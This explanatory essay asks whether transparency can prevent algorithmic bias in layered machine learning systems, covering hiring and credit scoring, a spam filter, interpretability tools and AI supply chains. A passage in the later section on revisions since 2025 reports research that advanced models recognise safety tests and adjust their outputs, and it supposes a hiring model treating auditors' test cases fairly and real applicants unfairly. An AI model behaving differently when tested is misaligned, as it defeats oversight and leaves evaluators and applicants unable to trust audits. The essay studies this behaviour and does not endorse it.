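# Algorithmic opacity in layered machine learning systems, and whether transparency can prevent algorithmic bias

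## The argument that transparency prevents bias

Algorithmic opacity means that people with a stake in an automated decision cannot find out how or why it was made. It can arise wherever software sorts people, including job applicants, borrowers and convicted offenders. The usual proposed remedy is transparency, on the reasoning that a system could not treat some groups worse than others unnoticed if outsiders could see how it works. According to the Open Government Partnership's *State of the Evidence Algorithmic Transparency* (2023), one review of 84 sets of AI principles and guidelines found that transparency was the most repeated principle. A Harvard study of 36 prominent documents found transparency and explainability in 94 percent of them.

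### A tool that screens applicants

Imagine a delivery company that receives 350 applications for jobs as dispatchers and uses software to choose which ones a recruiter will read. The software takes in three features, or items of input information, about each applicant: years of relevant experience, years spent out of work, and distance from home to the depot. A model turns the features into a score. In the simplest kind of model, each feature has a weight, a number that multiplies it, and the score is the sum:

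score = 2 × (years of experience) − 1.5 × (years out of work) − 0.1 × (kilometres from the depot)

An applicant with six years of experience and no employment gap, living ten kilometres away, scores 12 − 0 − 1 = 11. An otherwise identical applicant who spent two years out of work scores 8. If the recruiter reads only applications that score 10 or more, they will not read the second applicant's.

The figure of −1.5 came from training; nobody at the company picked it. The builders gave a program the records of past applicants and the outcome it had to predict, which was whether a recruiter had hired each person. The program then adjusted the weights until its scores matched those outcomes as closely as possible. If recruiters used to pass over people with gaps in their careers, training will give gaps a negative weight, and the tool will do the same even though no one wrote that rule.

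The groups that discrimination law covers are called protected groups. US credit law, for example, forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance or has exercised consumer-credit rights. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), issued by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), lists these grounds. The dispatcher tool has no feature for sex, but women more often leave paid work for a time to raise children, so years out of work partly stand in for sex. Such a feature is called a proxy. Distance from the depot could be a proxy for race in a segregated city.

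Establishing whether a particular number is a proxy can take a lot of work. In *Scalable Approaches to Transparency and Accountability in Decisionmaking Algorithms*, Brill (2015) described an example from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency of which Brill was then a commissioner. The FTC spent nearly four years examining the use of credit scores to price car insurance, and concluded that the scores were not acting as a proxy for race or sex in that setting.

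### When a difference is a bias

Suppose the 350 applicants are 200 men and 150 women, and 60 men and 30 women are selected. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who get the favourable outcome. Here it is 30 percent for men (60/200) and 20 percent for women (30/150). The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For women it is 20/30, or about 0.67.

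US practice has long treated a ratio below 0.8 that is also statistically significant as adverse impact, a sign that a selection method needs a closer look. Anyone can still compute the ratio, but the federal guidelines behind that practice, adopted by four agencies in 1978, are losing official support. A Justice Department opinion of June 2026 found their framework inconsistent with the main federal law on job discrimination, and the government removed references to them from its own hiring regulations on July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces that law among private employers, also planned to rescind its interpretive portions of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026, according to the National Law Review.

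The arithmetic cannot show whether the difference is wrong. Any tool that ranks people treats them differently, and Nicholas Diakopoulos, a researcher on algorithms and journalism, wrote in ACM Queue that prioritizing is discrimination by definition. Here, algorithmic bias means only an unjustified systematic difference in how a system treats people or groups. The company has at least the start of a justification for its 0.67 if time away from the job leaves dispatchers markedly worse at the work, but it has none if the weight only copies the old recruiters' taste.

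American legislators had to draw this line in the 1970s, when they widened a ban on discrimination in lending. Their papers, in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *H.R. 6516* (1976), show that they treated traits differently. The Senate committee held that race, colour, religion and national origin had nothing to do with creditworthiness, and the bill banned their use without exception. Age was harder because it did predict repayment, though in the opposite direction from what many lenders assumed. Many creditors turned the elderly away, but at the retailer Montgomery Ward, customers aged 65 and over were two to eight months behind on only 1.63 percent of the money they owed, compared with 7.95 percent for customers aged 18 to 24. The final bill let lenders use age in a statistically sound scoring system so long as the system did not count old age against anyone. Allowing lenders to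 act on a statistical difference that favoured the old, but not on one that harmed them, was a judgement about fairness that could not be derived from repayment rates alone.

### Transparency of what, and to whom

Opacity depends on who is looking. The engineer who built the dispatcher tool can read its three weights, but the recruiter sees only a score and the applicant only a rejection letter. The sociologist Jenna Burrell sorts the causes of opacity into secrecy, lack of technical skill and the way the models work.

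Transparency means making specified information about a system available to a specified audience, so a call for it is incomplete without specifying both. According to the OECD's *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2025), the term has no universally accepted definition. The report describes the principle as giving "internal or external actors" access to information for evaluation and accountability. An internal actor could be a company's own compliance officer. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2014), a US advocacy group, wanted far more disclosure, urging that data processes affecting individuals be made public.

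Diakopoulos and colleagues from the news industry and academia identified four layers to disclose, which he set out in the Columbia Journalism Review: the data, the model, the inferences (including their errors and uncertainty) and the interface through which people see the disclosure. For the dispatcher tool, these would be the records of past applicants, the features and weights, how often the tool misjudges people, and what applicants can read in the rejection letter. Different readers need different amounts of detail. Diakopoulos gives the example of an investigation of match-fixing in tennis, for which BuzzFeed News published a light explanatory article, a detailed methodology beneath it and the annotated source code beneath that. Stanford students used the more detailed disclosures to work out the names of all 15 players whom the journalists had deliberately left anonymous.

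Accountability is separate from transparency. It means that someone must answer for a system's results and can be made to change them. The delivery company could publish its ratio of 0.67 and then do nothing, if no court, regulator or customer could force it to act. A company can also be held accountable for a system that is not transparent. In its 2022 circular, the CFPB took the position that a lender whose model is too complex to understand is still liable if it cannot give rejected applicants accurate reasons. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, but this did not repeal the underlying statute.

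### Where the demand came from

The argument for transparency is older than machine learning. As credit bureaus built up files on consumers in the 1950s and 1960s, people grew uneasy about what the files contained. In 1970 Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which, as Brill recounted, let people see and correct their records. The act did not give them a right to know why a lender had refused them.

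Lenders were by then replacing the loan officer's judgement with point scores. A typical scoring system of the mid-1970s gave points for eight to twelve characteristics and compared the applicant's total with the records of earlier customers, much as the dispatcher tool does. It worked fairly well. At one large retailer in 1974, customers in the lowest band of scores were two to eight months behind on 10.23 percent of their balances, against 2.02 percent in the highest band. Some members of the Senate committee thought scoring was inherently discriminatory because it judged each applicant by the records of other people with similar characteristics, but the majority thought a careful system was fairer than the impressions of individual loan officers.

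The senators also decided that a refused applicant should be able to learn the reasons, which creditors had seldom given. Representative Leonor Sullivan had proposed such a right the year before, but it failed in committee on an 18–18 vote. The senators declined to require written reasons in every case because of the cost. Instead, creditors would have to give reasons on request, which could be as brief as a ticked box beside "length of employment" or "time in residence". The senators expected applicants to correct mistakes and learn what lenders look for. Above all, they expected lenders to behave better, since a creditor who may have to explain a decision is "much less likely to rest it on improper grounds", according to the committee's report in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. This was already a modest form of the argument that transparency prevents bias, in which the lender discloses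 the main reasons for one decision to one applicant.

Forty years later the demand had grown to cover whole industries. Pasquale (2015), in *The Black Box Society*, argued that Silicon Valley and Wall Street firms watch everyone else closely while keeping their own methods secret, and that secrecy makes self-serving and reckless conduct easy to hide. EPIC was already using the phrase "algorithmic transparency" in Tokyo in October 2014, though other writers often credit it to Diakopoulos and Michael Koliska, who published a study of the subject in news media in 2016. The FTC put algorithmic transparency on the agenda of a new research office in March 2015, according to Hunton's *FTC Forms Office of Technology Research and Investigation*. Aula and Erkkilä (2024), in *AI Transparency*, trace the demand to the opacity of computational systems, the rise of online platforms and digital surveillance,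 and only the first is about how a model works.

### The four premises

Advocates usually give the argument in a sentence. Many of them want transparency, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Algorithmic transparency* (2016), to ensure that algorithms are not producing unfair or discriminatory outcomes. Spelled out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Decision systems are becoming harder to see into.
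2. Opacity hides bias, and it hides what a system's builders designed it to do.
3. Transparency exposes both.
4. Those responsible correct what transparency exposes.

So transparency prevents bias.

The first premise is that systems have become more complex. A formula with three weights fits on an index card, but few modern systems are that simple. EPIC (2017) warned a Senate committee that many organizations now make automated decisions using techniques they do not understand themselves.

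The second makes two claims that are easily confused. One is that applicants cannot object to a bias they cannot see, such as the weight the tool gives to career gaps. The other is that opacity can hide a system's purpose. The company may advertise for the best dispatchers while the tool's builders have trained it to predict who will stay longest at the starting wage, and a rejected applicant would have no way to tell. Ashkan Soltani, then the FTC's chief technologist, was describing the worry about purpose when he told Computerworld that the public had little insight into the incentives behind algorithms. The two problems can occur separately, since a system with a hidden purpose may still treat every group alike, and one with an honest purpose may have a bias nobody intended.

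The third premise is that disclosure reveals these facts, which requires the audience to find the career-gap weight in whatever the company releases and recognize what it does. The fourth is that the company then retrains the tool, by choice or because a court, a regulator or bad publicity forces it to.

The conclusion could mean either that transparency is necessary to prevent bias or that it is sufficient on its own. The second premise supports necessity only if there is no other way to find or avoid bias. A tester who sent the company pairs of applications, identical except for the applicant's sex, might find bias without seeing the model's weights. Sufficiency rests on the third and fourth premises. Haughn gives a popular version of the sufficiency claim in *algorithmic transparency*, a 2015 dictionary entry, which says that builders would be unlikely to include discriminatory elements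 if all the details were going to be public. Pasquale and Brill claim less for transparency. The publisher's summary of Pasquale's book calls it "only the first step", and Brill told the audience it was "not the whole answer".

Transparency can also reveal bias too late to prevent it. The dispatcher tool selected 30 women, but would have selected 45 at the men's rate. If the company publishes that result after the hiring round, it has detected a difference, and perhaps a bias, but recruiters have already missed 15 applications they would otherwise have read. Correcting the tool at that point helps the women who apply next year. To help this year's applicants, transparency has to make the company careful in advance because it expects to have to explain itself, as the senators of 1976 hoped. This requires more of the company, which must look for bias in its own tool before anyone outside has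 complained.

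## Three reasons people cannot see how a system decides

A rejected applicant for the dispatcher job may be unable to find out why the tool gave her a low score. In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguished three obstacles, any of which could be the cause: secrecy, lack of technical skill, or the way the model works. She wrote about systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters, search engines and credit scores. She argued that recognizing which obstacles a system has is key to choosing a remedy.

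### Who is in the dark, and what would help

Secrecy prevents everyone outside the organization, including experts, from seeing how a system decides. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, give the example of New York City, which matches pupils to schools with an algorithm that combines priority rules and random numbers. Officials do not disclose the process to families, citing trade secrets and the risk that parents would game the system. The remedy for secrecy is disclosure, though whether such reasons justify withholding it is a separate dispute. Where publication would do harm, an organization can instead show the sensitive parts to a trusted auditor, an option Cofone and Strandburg raise for information that would help people game the system.

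Lack of skill affects a different set of people. If the delivery company published its tool's code, an engineer could read it, but most applicants could not, and probably neither could the recruiter or a judge. Education is the remedy, but not everyone needs it, because an applicant who cannot read code still gains something if a journalist or a regulator can.

The third reason is that even the people who built a system may be unable to understand how it decides. Training adjusts many weights together solely to make the predictions fit, so the result need not match concepts a person would use. Burrell described a mismatch between this kind of optimization and "the demands of human-scale reasoning"; *Data over dialogue* (2025), which is about AI in medicine, calls this a "cognitive mismatch". Builders can avoid the problem by choosing a simpler model. Otherwise, people can test the model's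 outcomes instead of trying to read it, for example by comparing the selection rates of men and women.

A remedy for one obstacle generally does not remove the others. A programming course will not give an applicant access to a file that the company keeps secret. Publishing a neural network's weights does not help someone who cannot code, and does not much help someone who can. A formula with three weights is easy to understand, but only for people who are allowed to see it. Tests of outcomes get around the most obstacles, since a tester does not need to see or understand the code. However, the tester still needs the company's results or permission to submit test cases, and a difference in selection rates does not reveal its cause.

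### Reading the weights of a spam filter

Burrell tested and altered code as part of her research. She examined a spam filter that scores an email by which of 1,899 words it contains. A filter with the same vocabulary size and the same two highest-ranking words appears as homework in Andrew Ng's online machine learning course, and the instructions, *Programming Exercise 6*, show how it works.

The software first tidies the email. It puts everything in lower case, cuts words down to their stems (so that "discounts" and "discounted" both become "discount") and replaces each dollar sign with the word "dollar". It then goes through the vocabulary and records a 1 for every word that appears in the email and a 0 for every word that does not. One sample email in the exercise produces 45 ones and 1,854 zeros. The score is a weighted sum, just as in the dispatcher tool:

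score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₈₉₉x₁₈₉₉ + b

Here each x is the 1 or 0 for a word, each w is that word's weight, and b is a constant that training sets along with the weights. If the score is above zero, the filter marks the email as spam. After training on 4,000 emails, the filter in the exercise correctly classified about 98.5 percent of 1,000 new ones.

This is a good test because Burrell had the code and could read it, which rules out secrecy and lack of skill. The model is also about as simple as machine learning gets. Any remaining difficulty had to come from the mismatch.

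One of the weights she looked up was for "Nigeria". Emails offering a share of a Nigerian fortune are a well-known fraud, so a filter might well have learned to penalize the country's name, making honest emails from Nigerians who mention it more likely to be marked as spam. The weight was −0.001861, while the highest weights were 0.500810 for "our" and 0.464474 for "click". A word that appears in an email adds its weight to the spam score, so "Nigeria" lowers the score very slightly, by about 1/269 of the amount that "our" raises it.

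That showed that this filter does not penalize the name, but not whether honest email from Nigeria gets through as often as email from elsewhere. Nigerian writers may favour other words that have high weights, and to find out, someone would have to run many real emails through the filter and compare the results.

Burrell also took an email that the filter had marked as spam and deleted the mentions of money and the word "please", and the filter let it through. This shows that the email would have passed without those words, but it doesn't establish that they were the reason for the verdict, because other deletions might have worked too. Suppose an email has a score of 0.4 and contains both "our" and "click", each of which adds more than 0.4. Deleting either word would bring the score below zero, so there is no basis for calling one of them the reason rather than the other. An email with 45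 words from the vocabulary allows about 35 trillion combinations of deletions, and a great many of them might change the verdict.

A list of all 45 weights would be a complete and correct account of the calculation, but it would look nothing like the reason a person would give, which is that a stranger is promising millions in return for a small fee. "Our" and "please" are ordinary words that happened to help separate spam from other mail in the training examples. Reading the weights therefore worked well for answering a narrow question about one feature, but poorly for explaining to the recipient why this message was flagged.

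### Published weights that nobody can interpret

Suppose the delivery company replaces its formula with a large neural network and puts all the weights online. The weights are no longer secret, and many engineers have the skill to load them. Creel (2020) explains in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that an engineer with the input and the weights could trace the response of every artificial neuron through the network and so predict the output. The engineer would still not know why the network got the answer right, or how much each neuron contributed.

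Burrell's distinction covers this case fairly easily, since only the mismatch remains. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) uses the term "per se opacity" for models whose logic is formally accessible but which even expert users cannot follow. It contrasts this with "accidental" opacity, which comes from secrecy, thin documentation or a badly designed interface, and recommends reducing accidental opacity and learning to manage the per se kind.

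But although the company in this example has published the weights, it may still be keeping secret what matters most to applicants, namely the records it trained the network on and the outcome it trained the network to predict. Cofone and Strandburg count a system's objectives and training data among the disclosures that permit real scrutiny even when nobody can follow the model. Applicants could not tell from the weights, for instance, that the network predicts who will stay longest at the starting wage.

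Publishing the weights still helps. Anyone who has them can run the network on thousands of invented applications, including pairs that differ only in a career gap, and the company cannot refuse. Disclosure does not cure the mismatch, but it makes the other remedy, testing outcomes, much easier, so the remedies are less separate in practice than they would look in a table of obstacles and cures.

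### Opaque to whom, and in what respect

Philosophers of science were arguing about opacity before Burrell wrote, mostly because of computer simulations that no one could check by hand. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defined a process as opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything about it that is relevant to knowledge. By this definition, the dispatcher tool could be opaque to an applicant today and transparent to her later. Humphreys called opacity "essential" only when the knower's limits make such knowledge impossible. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees, which fits the spam filter, where some questions had clear answers and others did not.

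In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek narrowed the definition, calling a process opaque to people who can neither access nor survey the steps of its justification. This is closer to a rejected applicant's complaint. She may not care about tracing the calculation, but she wants to know whether its result was a good reason to turn her down.

Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of skill and identifies three things an expert with full access might still not know: which algorithm the system follows, how the code carries it out, and what happened when the code ran on a particular machine with particular data. Knowing one does not guarantee knowing another. For instance, cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey computed the same mathematical function with two standard software packages. They knew what both programs were supposed to calculate, but had to compare the results to discover coding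 errors that their field had been unaware of.

The data used in a run may matter most for bias. Creel's example is software that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime, partly from the number of earlier arrests. If police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same conduct, the scores will reflect that difference, and neither the algorithm nor the code will show it. An investigator has to know how the data were produced. Likewise, only the old hiring records could show that the dispatcher tool's weight on career gaps reflects the recruiters' habits. Publishing the source code may therefore not reveal where the bias entered.

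Creel also rejects Humphreys' idea that a computation would become transparent if someone slowed it down enough for a person to examine each step. For a long program, the examination could take longer than a human lifetime, and even a completed one might not reveal how the steps combine to produce the result. The spam filter is a small example of this, because a person could add up 45 weights in a few minutes and still find the explanation unsatisfying.

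Emily Sullivan, another philosopher, doubts that complexity or opacity by itself limits understanding. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) cites her alternative, "link uncertainty", which concerns how well evidence connects a model to what it is supposed to represent. In the dispatcher's case, the missing link would be evidence that people with career gaps do the job worse, which publishing all three weights would not provide.

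### Revisions since 2025

Recent writers have mostly kept Burrell's distinction and divided it further. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) sorts cases by who lacks the knowledge. In "shallow" opacity, the person affected does not know how a system reached its output, but the institution could find out. In "standard" opacity, the experts do not know either. In "deep" opacity, the experts could not possibly know. Müller's examples of deep opacity come from privacy. Nobody can guarantee that anonymous records will stay anonymous, because a future method or a second set of records might reveal who the people are. The same reasoning would apply to a company that says its applicant data contain no trace of race, because the company can rule out only what the methods it has tried could detect.

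Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, divide the mismatch into two kinds of opacity. "Prediction opacity" means not knowing what patterns in the world a trained network has picked up, and "learning opacity" means not understanding how training produced its weights. Training repeatedly changes a network's initial weights to reduce error. Each change depends on the weights left by earlier changes, so a small difference in the initial weights or the data can grow into a large one. This makes training hard to understand even with full access to the process. Stein and Raidl think some of this difficulty may be irreducible, because a procedure without these properties would be a fundamentally different way of learning.

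Their argument is conceptual and rests on an analogy with complex systems in nature. It applies less to a linear spam filter like Ng's, whose training problem has a single best solution, so the starting point should not matter. The practical damage is also limited for an auditor. An auditor who finds that a network penalizes career gaps can still report the penalty, even if they never learn which part of training caused it.

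In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) raises a more serious challenge to the remedies, extending Burrell's list to six forms of opacity and asking whether disclosure would be enough for each. The answer is a plain yes only for commercial secrecy. Rost's example is COMPAS, a sentencing tool whose maker treats its workings as a trade secret, although any reviewer with statistical training could assess them. What Rost calls "adversarial" opacity is at the other extreme. Advanced models can recognize safety tests with an accuracy approaching 80 percent and adjust their outputs, so an evaluator with the weights and the training logs may still be unable to tell how a model will behave in ordinary use. This undermines outcome testing, which was supposed to work when reading the model failed. In principle, a hiring model could treat an auditor's paired applications evenly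 and real ones unevenly, though Rost reports no such case.

Some of the other additions stretch the meaning of "opacity". "Self-referential" opacity, for instance, describes an AI company that writes its own safety rules, runs its own tests and interprets the results. Outsiders might see all of this and still have no power to object, which is a failure of accountability. Rost offers the scheme as hypotheses, drawn from one analyst's ratings of six cases.

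Cofone and Strandburg doubt that the mismatch is as unavoidable as it sounds. A system's developers choose the type of model, which determines how hard the system will be to understand. Cofone and Strandburg report that the performance lost by using a more explainable model varies but is often small, and they conclude that nobody should take a claim of technical opacity at face value. A company that picks a neural network when a readable formula would have been nearly as accurate makes itself harder to hold to account, and may have an interest in doing so. The mismatch then starts to resemble secrecy, and a regulator could reasonably ask the company what simpler models it tried and how much worse they did. A linear model worked well enough for the spam filter, and its linearity let Burrell rule out a penalty on "Nigeria" by looking up one number. In a neural network trained on the same emails,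 the word's effect would have depended on many weights and on the other words in the message.

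## How layers of computation and stacked models add to opacity

Each layer of a neural network takes the previous layer's results as its input, so the effect of one feature can depend on all the others. This cannot happen in a linear model like Burrell's spam filter.

Decisions can also be layered across organizations. The delivery company may buy its tool from a vendor that adapted a larger developer's model, which was trained on someone else's data. This stacking adds secrecy to the complexity, because each supplier usually knows little about any part but its own.

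### A penalty that appears only in combination

Suppose the dispatcher tool is now a small neural network with two new yes/no features. One of them, x₁, is 1 if the applicant has been out of work for more than a year. The other, x₂, is 1 if the applicant can work only during school hours. The network combines them in a hidden unit, which is a number it computes on the way to the score:

h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

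The score then falls by 2h. Because of the "max", h stays at zero unless x₁ + x₂ − 1 is positive, which happens for only one of the four kinds of applicant:

| Long gap (x₁) | School hours only (x₂) | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | h | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

An auditor might start with an applicant who has no long employment gap and is not limited to working during school hours, change one feature at a time, and report that neither affects the score. This is true of each feature alone, but applicants with both lose two points, and they are probably mostly mothers returning to work.

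The result depends on which application the auditor starts with. If the applicant can already work only during school hours, adding a long gap lowers the score by two points, so an auditor who repeats the check on many real applications will find the penalty. Averaging the results can hide it again. If one applicant in ten is limited to school hours, a long gap lowers the score by two points for that tenth and has no effect for everyone else, so the average reduction is 0.2 points, the same as for living two kilometres further from the depot in the original formula.

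With two yes/no features, the auditor can try all four combinations, but thirty such features have 435 pairs and just over a billion combinations. Extra layers also let the network make one condition depend on another. Suppose the next layer computes max(0, h − x₃), where x₃ is 1 if a current employee recommended the applicant, and the score falls by twice that number instead. The penalty then disappears for anyone with a recommendation. An auditor who tried every combination of gaps and hours, but only on recommended applicants, would not detect the penalty.

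### What researchers can read inside a large network

A patient reader could still work all this out from the weights, because there are only a handful and each hidden unit has one clear function. Units in large networks rarely do. Training tends to spread each concept over many units and make each unit help represent many concepts, which researchers call superposition.

Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes while processing one input, and a network can use combinations of them to represent more concepts than it has units. Suppose a network with two units represents a long career gap by the activations (1, 0), school hours only by (−0.5, 0.87), and a long commute by (−0.5, −0.87). The concepts interfere somewhat when several occur together. Someone who sees only the first unit's value of −0.5 cannot tell whether it stands for school hours or a long commute, and switching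 that unit off would disturb all three concepts. To interpret the network, an investigator needs to look at both units together and know the three patterns, which training does not label.

On the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the research website of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, researchers write of modern language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". They have made some progress. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn a model's activations into English. One copy of a language model describes the activations, and a second copy tries to rebuild them from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the activations closely, so the description has to carry information about them. The descriptions grew more informative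 during training in all three Claude models tested, and could mention a user's gender or occupation when the context revealed it. However, the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable, so the two copies could in principle settle on wording that helps rebuild the activations but misleads a person. The researchers used other methods to check their case studies.

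A second tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in a text, some of which contribute mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report an improved version in *Circuits Updates* that sorts the activations into clusters, largely discards the clusters that give poor readouts, and filters out spurious words. This version recovers the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, though they describe the work as preliminary.

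Fully explaining how a network works is no longer the main goal of two leading interpretability groups. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team there used to concentrate on breaking networks down into understandable components, but now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as investigating why a model misbehaved.

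These tools are most useful to an auditor of a hiring model who already has a question, such as whether the model encodes an applicant's sex. Finding that it does would not show that the score depends on sex. The tools also do not list every combination of features that lowers the score, and an auditor would need that list to rule out a penalty like the one on mothers.

### Who sees which part of a stacked system

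*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reports that more than 250 commercial AI tools now cover the stages of hiring. An employer can combine one company's résumé reader with another's ranking model and add its own pass mark. The paper reviews the research and three laws on AI in hiring, and compares what each party controls with what it cannot find out. The rows below for the vendor, employer and applicant follow that comparison, and the other rows fill in the rest of the chain for the dispatcher tool.

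| Party | Contributes | Can normally see | Normally cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Records of past applicants | How it gathered and labelled the records | What others train on them |
| Base-model developer | A general language model | Its own training data and weights | How customers adapt and use the model |
| Vendor | Adapts the model to score dispatchers | The adaptation and the scoring method | How the tool performs on each employer's applicants |
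| Employer | Chooses the tool and sets the pass mark | Scores and selections | The vendor's algorithm and training data |
| Recruiter | Picks from the applications above the pass mark | Those applications | The applications the software rejected |
| Applicant | An application | The decision | The features, scoring method and pass mark |

The employer cannot inspect the vendor's algorithm, and the vendor may be unable to test it for bias because it has no reliable record of applicants' race or sex. A job platform may hold the applicant data that an employer needs for an audit but have no duty to share it.

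*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) represents such a chain as a network, with arrows running from each dataset or model to whatever someone builds from it. A company typically knows its direct suppliers and sometimes their suppliers, but not the whole network. If the data supplier sold the same applicant records to both the base-model developer and the vendor, the finished tool may be overconfident about people who resemble those in the records, and the employer would have no reason to check. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of the parties affected by AI supply chains, adds that errors from overlapping data can disproportionately affect particular groups.

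Taking the finished product apart does not help much, because adapting a model mixes the contributions together. Hopkins and colleagues compare the result to a blended soup rather than joined Lego bricks, which keep their shape. If the dispatcher tool discriminates, the cause could be the base model, the vendor's changes or a use that neither the model's developer nor the vendor intended. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) therefore recommends that developers of base models disclose their supply-chain relationships. With a list of suppliers, an investigator would know whom to ask about a bias, though the list itself would not reveal one. The investigator could also see which employers rely on the same base model and might be turning away the same people for the same reason.

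Sharma and Molamohammadi claim that even if all the parties cooperated, no single one would see enough to audit the whole system. This seems too strong for detecting bias, since an employer that knows each applicant's sex and final outcome can compute an impact ratio without understanding any of the parts. The claim is more convincing for finding the causes of bias. A vendor may not have kept the version of the model that rejected someone last spring, and the employer may not have recorded the pass mark it was using, in which case cooperating later would not recover the missing information.

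### Explanations lose accuracy along the chain

The companies could try explaining their parts to one another to make up for what they cannot see. Hopkins and colleagues studied how well this would work for a hiring tool. In their example, one service reads scanned résumés, another extracts the text, a third rates the candidate, and the hiring tool makes a recommendation. To explain a rejection, an employer must combine its suppliers' explanations with its own.

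Here an explanation is a set of numbers giving the effect of a small change in each input. The employer combines explanations by multiplying these numbers. If the vendor reports that each extra year of experience raises a candidate's rating by 0.5, and the employer's tool adds 4 points for each unit of rating, each extra year adds 2 points. Both figures are estimates, because companies obtain them by varying an input and fitting a straight line to the results. If each estimate is 10 percent too high, the product of two is 21 percent too high, and the product of five is 61 percent too high.

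Hopkins and colleagues prove a general version for errors that are random and average out to zero. For a straight chain of d models, it says:

final error ≤ C^(d−1) × (first supplier's error) + K × (1 + C + … + C^(d−2))

The error is the expected squared distance between the available explanation and the best one, which someone with access to the entire chain could compute. C and K are constants that depend on the models and the noise in the estimates. If C is greater than 1, the limit on the error grows exponentially with the length of the chain, and Hopkins and colleagues show that errors can reach this limit.

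They also simulated chains of small networks on artificial data. As the chains grew longer and each model drew on more suppliers, the combined explanations differed more in direction from those computed with full access. People who followed a combined explanation would have had to change more about themselves to reverse a rejection.

Part of this loss comes from the cost of running trials. The simulations used only 50 or 100 trial inputs to estimate each explanation, and more would have reduced the error. Hopkins and colleagues assume that an employer would not pay to run hundreds or thousands of trials through its suppliers' models for every explanation. Suppliers could remove much of the problem by letting employers test their models cheaply, without revealing any code.

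### Stages that pass and a process that fails

Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a larger employer. Software screens the applications, and recruiters interview the applicants who pass.

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Passed the software | 500 (50%) | 420 (42%) | 0.84 |
| Passed the interview, of those interviewed | 250 (50%) | 175 (41.7%) | 0.83 |
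| Hired, of all who applied | 250 (25%) | 175 (17.5%) | 0.70 |

The software and the interviews each have a ratio above 0.8, but the ratios multiply, so the ratio for the whole process is only about 0.70 (0.84 × 0.83). With this many applicants, the difference is also too large to plausibly be due to chance, so it counts as adverse impact. A process with five stages, each with a ratio of 0.84, would have an overall ratio of 0.42.

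This can go unnoticed even if nobody conceals anything. The vendor can truthfully report 0.84 for its software. If the employer's records start with the 920 people whom the software passed, the employer can calculate only the 0.83 ratio. Calculating the overall ratio of 0.70 requires someone to keep count from application to job offer.

*Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) compares the chances of qualified people from two groups in a two-stage hiring process. It shows that one group's advantage or disadvantage at each stage multiplies to give the final one. This holds if nobody gets a job without an interview and both stages judge people by their fitness for the job. The second condition often fails. Someone who would make a good dispatcher may have a poor résumé because nobody taught them to write one. Software that screens résumés could then be perfectly fair to people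 with good résumés and still unfair to good dispatchers.

The multiplication also means that a single stage can look biased in a process that is fair overall. In an example from Bower and colleagues, 90 people from a majority and 10 from a minority apply, 20 get interviews and 2 get jobs. If the employer triples the minority's chance of an interview relative to the majority's, then cuts their relative chance of a job to a third, the expected number of minority hires is 0.2. That is 10% of the jobs, which matches the minority's share of the applicants, but an audit of either stage alone would show a large disparity. This kind of repair is limited by the number of minority applicants who pass the first stage. If only one or two do, the employer cannot hire more than that at the second.

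Each stage can also meet a different standard of fairness. Sharma and Molamohammadi describe a résumé reader that ignores protected traits, a ranking model that aims for equal selection rates, and an employer's pass mark that satisfies the 0.8 rule. Every company can say it has complied, but the combined system may still discriminate.

### Why fair parts need not make a fair whole

Those examples compare groups. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, mainly used a stricter definition that compares individuals. It starts from a distance D(u, v) between 0 and 1, which measures how different two people u and v are for the task at hand. If their chances of a favourable outcome are p(u) and p(v), a system is fair when, for every pair of people,

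|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v)

Two equally qualified applicants have a distance of 0 and must have the same chance. If two applicants have a distance of 0.1, their chances may differ by up to ten percentage points.

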